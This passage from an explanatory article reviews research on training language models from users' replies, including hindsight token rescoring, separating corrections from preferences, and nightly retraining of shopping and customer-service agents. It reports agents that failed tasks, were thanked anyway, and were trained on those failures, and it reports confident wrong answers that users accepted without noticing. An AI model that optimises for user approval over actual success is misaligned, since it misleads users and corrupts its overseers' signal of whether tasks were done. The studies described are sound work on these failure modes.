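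This kind of training uses only whether a comment was positive or negative. Liu and colleagues tested whether the comment's content also helps. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn negative comments. In one version it saw only the request, and in another it also saw the original answer and the user's comment. They trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers.

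They used two tests, both graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers. WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users. The table shows the results with WildChat data, where higher scores are better:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
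| Old answers, marked as good or bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions. But on the long requests, it did much worse than having the stronger model answer random requests, and it left Vicuna worse than with no training.

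Liu and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested directly. The training may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or it may teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which would help when a question is vague but hurt when the instructions are detailed and clear.

Another of their results supports the second explanation. Using LMSYS conversations, they had a reward model choose between answers written with and without access to the user's complaint. The model chose the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when given both the request and the complaint, but only 19% of the time when given the request alone. An answer tailored to a later comment is often a worse answer to the original question. For example, one user who asks for a plot may want labels on the axis, but another may not.

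### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Both of these methods need a separate step to find the feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid this step in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* by having the model reassess its answer in light of the user's reply. Language models can often correct themselves after a complaint, but the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, and the researchers wanted to make it permanent.

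A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. After the user replies, the researchers put the reply into the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. They then calculate how likely the same model would have been to write each token of its answer if it had known what was coming. The training signal for token *yᵢ* is the change in its log-probability:

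signal(*yᵢ*) = log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the conversation before the answer, *o* is the user's reply, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁ are the earlier tokens of the answer, and π is the model's probability. If the reply makes a token more likely, the signal is positive and training raises the model's probability of writing that token, while a reply that makes the token less likely has the opposite effect.

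In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer to be YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the signals might be:

| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

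The model's mistake was to continue after "YES", so the method puts most of the penalty on the comma that follows it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right. The method also doesn't need human raters, a reward model or a new answer from the model.

Replies that have nothing to do with the answer usually produce little signal. When a user asked for a friendly email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the signal was close to zero throughout. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. The second case has the same weakness as the y-axis example, because the user had originally asked for a friendly email.

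Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method. They assume that users choose their replies according to how valuable each reply is to them, and that the model responds to a reply exactly as the rules of probability require. Added up over a whole answer *y* and averaged over the replies users might send, the signal then equals

*r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

where *r* is how good the answer is for the user and *Z* is a normalising term. The researchers call these assumptions idealised. *Z* also depends on the answer, so if a better answer made every possible reply equally more valuable, the two terms would cancel and the signal would be zero. And *r* can only reflect what the user's replies express. A user who is happy with a wrong answer will push the model towards it.

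### What 14,000 conversations changed

For their main test, the researchers used WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections. It has about 20,000 conversations, of which 14,000 include a user's reply to an answer. These gave about 50,000 examples. The researchers trained four models, including two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from China. They also trained the larger Qwen3 on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

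In the table, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of a reference model, and IFEval measures whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. All scores are percentages:

| | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Maths and coding | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
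| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every test with the selected conversations. The smaller one improved a lot on AlpacaEval, but its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the model is good at interpreting replies. With random conversations, the larger model improved less and got slightly worse at maths and coding. The other two models, both versions of Olmo 3, mostly improved slightly. Changes of a point or less could easily be noise.

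When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those answers, so the Qwen models were rescoring answers from other models. As at Cursor, users' responses to a different model's output can push training in the wrong direction, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the method.

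The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. They warn that someone could use the same process to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method doesn't distinguish reasonable corrections from harmful ones.

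### Separating corrections from preferences

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address the y-axis problem by splitting each reply into parts and treating them differently. Their test is whether a good answer to the original request could have left something out:

| Part of the reply | Test | Example | Share in real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every fully correct answer must include it | Correcting a false statement | 19% |
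| Refinement | Some correct answers include it and others don't | Asking for an analogy with a kitchen | 43% |
| Neither | It gives no reliable lesson about the original request | Asking for an unrelated poem | 38% |

Qwen3-8B sorted the users' replies itself and classified only about a fifth of them as justifying a change to how it normally answers.

The researchers use the hindsight method to train the model's default behaviour on the fixes alone. They use the refinements to train a second component, which takes the request and a draft answer and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. They don't train on the rest of the reply.

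The researchers first tested this on simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 without training, 49.6 when the hindsight method used whole replies, and 55.9 with the selective method. Ministral 3 scored 49.8, 48.7 and 53.2, in the same order. The selective method has an advantage because it can revise its draft, but it still beat the whole-reply method when the researchers switched off this second component.

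The gains from real WildChat feedback were smaller. Ministral 3 improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but by only about one point in how often a reward model rated its answers higher than the ones in the logs. Training examples in which the draft needed no change were important. When the researchers left them out, the IFEval score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6.

Real feedback may help less because it is harder to use. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback from simulated users met all three conditions in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared similar tasks. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a company could learn from real ones.

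### Retraining a model every night

The WildChat experiments train a model once on old conversations, but a company that learned from replies continuously would create a feedback loop. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens over weeks and months, using models small enough to run on a phone.

In most of the experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop. Each day it attempted 30 requests, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. That night, the model trained on those attempts and recent ones from earlier nights. It was tested regularly on 50 other shopping tasks, where it scored about 13 out of 100 before any training.

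When the judge knew whether each purchase was right, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. In five runs that each lasted a year, the model judged itself and could see the customer's reaction. The average score peaked at 52 in the first week and was 5 at the end of the year.

Kongsilp therefore built a separate judge that the nightly training couldn't change and that read only the request and the customer's reaction. The judge failed when customers were polite. In one case, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this the highest possible rating, so the model trained on the failed attempt.

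Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after the first night, to scores between 0 and 3, and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three such failures. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. The model learned from only a few attempts on the first night, so one bad example could make up much of its training. After that, a model that had stopped buying things could produce only failures, and customers thanked it for some of those too. Nearly all the attempts that the three collapsed runs learned from were failures.

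The next version of the judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. It misclassified 1.0% of the reactions in which customers complained politely or gave up as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear approval was rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge was given the outcome. By day 60, the four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp couldn't explain this decline.

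The improvement in reading polite reactions is also less impressive than it looks, because the new judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the test message from the loafers customer.

### When the customer can't see the result

In the shop experiment, the simulated customers always knew whether the purchase was right. The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the database.

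One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The judge correctly classified the thanks as sincere approval. Over 30 days, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons were failures where the customer had thanked the agent.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed before and after the 30 days, averaged over three runs. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks but never on telecom:

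| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, customers' reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, customers' reactions | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

The larger model's airline results were the most clearly damaged. The customers' reactions can't explain all of the decline, because the models also got worse at telecom tasks when they learned only from real successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, which may have narrowed what the models could do.

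A better judge of reactions wouldn't have solved the problem, because a customer's reaction depends on what the customer knows. If a success and a failure look the same to customers, they will react the same way to both. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 conversations, and half of its customers thank it whatever happened. It will get 10 thanks for successes and 40 for failures, so 80% of the conversations it learns from will be failures, the same share as if the company had picked conversations at random.

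Customers' reactions can be a worse-than-random signal of success when the right action disappoints them. Before any training, the judge detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. The agent is supposed to refuse some airline requests, and customers are probably less likely to thank it for refusing than for wrongly agreeing. Similarly, patients rated doctors lower for correctly withholding antibiotics.

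### How far the small experiments generalise

Kongsilp's models were tiny by current standards, and in the shop they mostly learned just to complete a purchase. Each comparison is based on three to five runs. A large company would train on far more conversations at a time, so a single polite customer couldn't ruin its model, but more data wouldn't remove an error that most customers share.

The customers were also simulated, and Kongsilp chose how often those in the shop would be polite about a failure. The experiments show how politeness can affect this kind of training, but they don't measure how often real people thank an assistant that has failed them. The argument about hidden outcomes depends less on these details, because real customers can't see a company's database either.

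Real conversations contain many failures that users don't mention. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It judged that 63% involved a failure, and that in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Some users had accepted a confident but wrong answer, and others had simply left. In most of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never commented on the answer. In conversations with several messages, users gave no sign of 50% of the failures.

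These figures depend on how a language model classified failures, and its criteria may be stricter than the user's. A second model agreed with 94% of the classifications, but both models may have made the same mistakes.

To see whether newer models have the same problem, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures fell from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still classified as invisible. It was almost inevitable that most would be invisible, because no user saw the new answers and could complain about them.

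Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. Potts and Sudhof worry more about subjects with few complaints, where users may not recognise mistakes. A model that learns from users' replies would get the least correction in those subjects.
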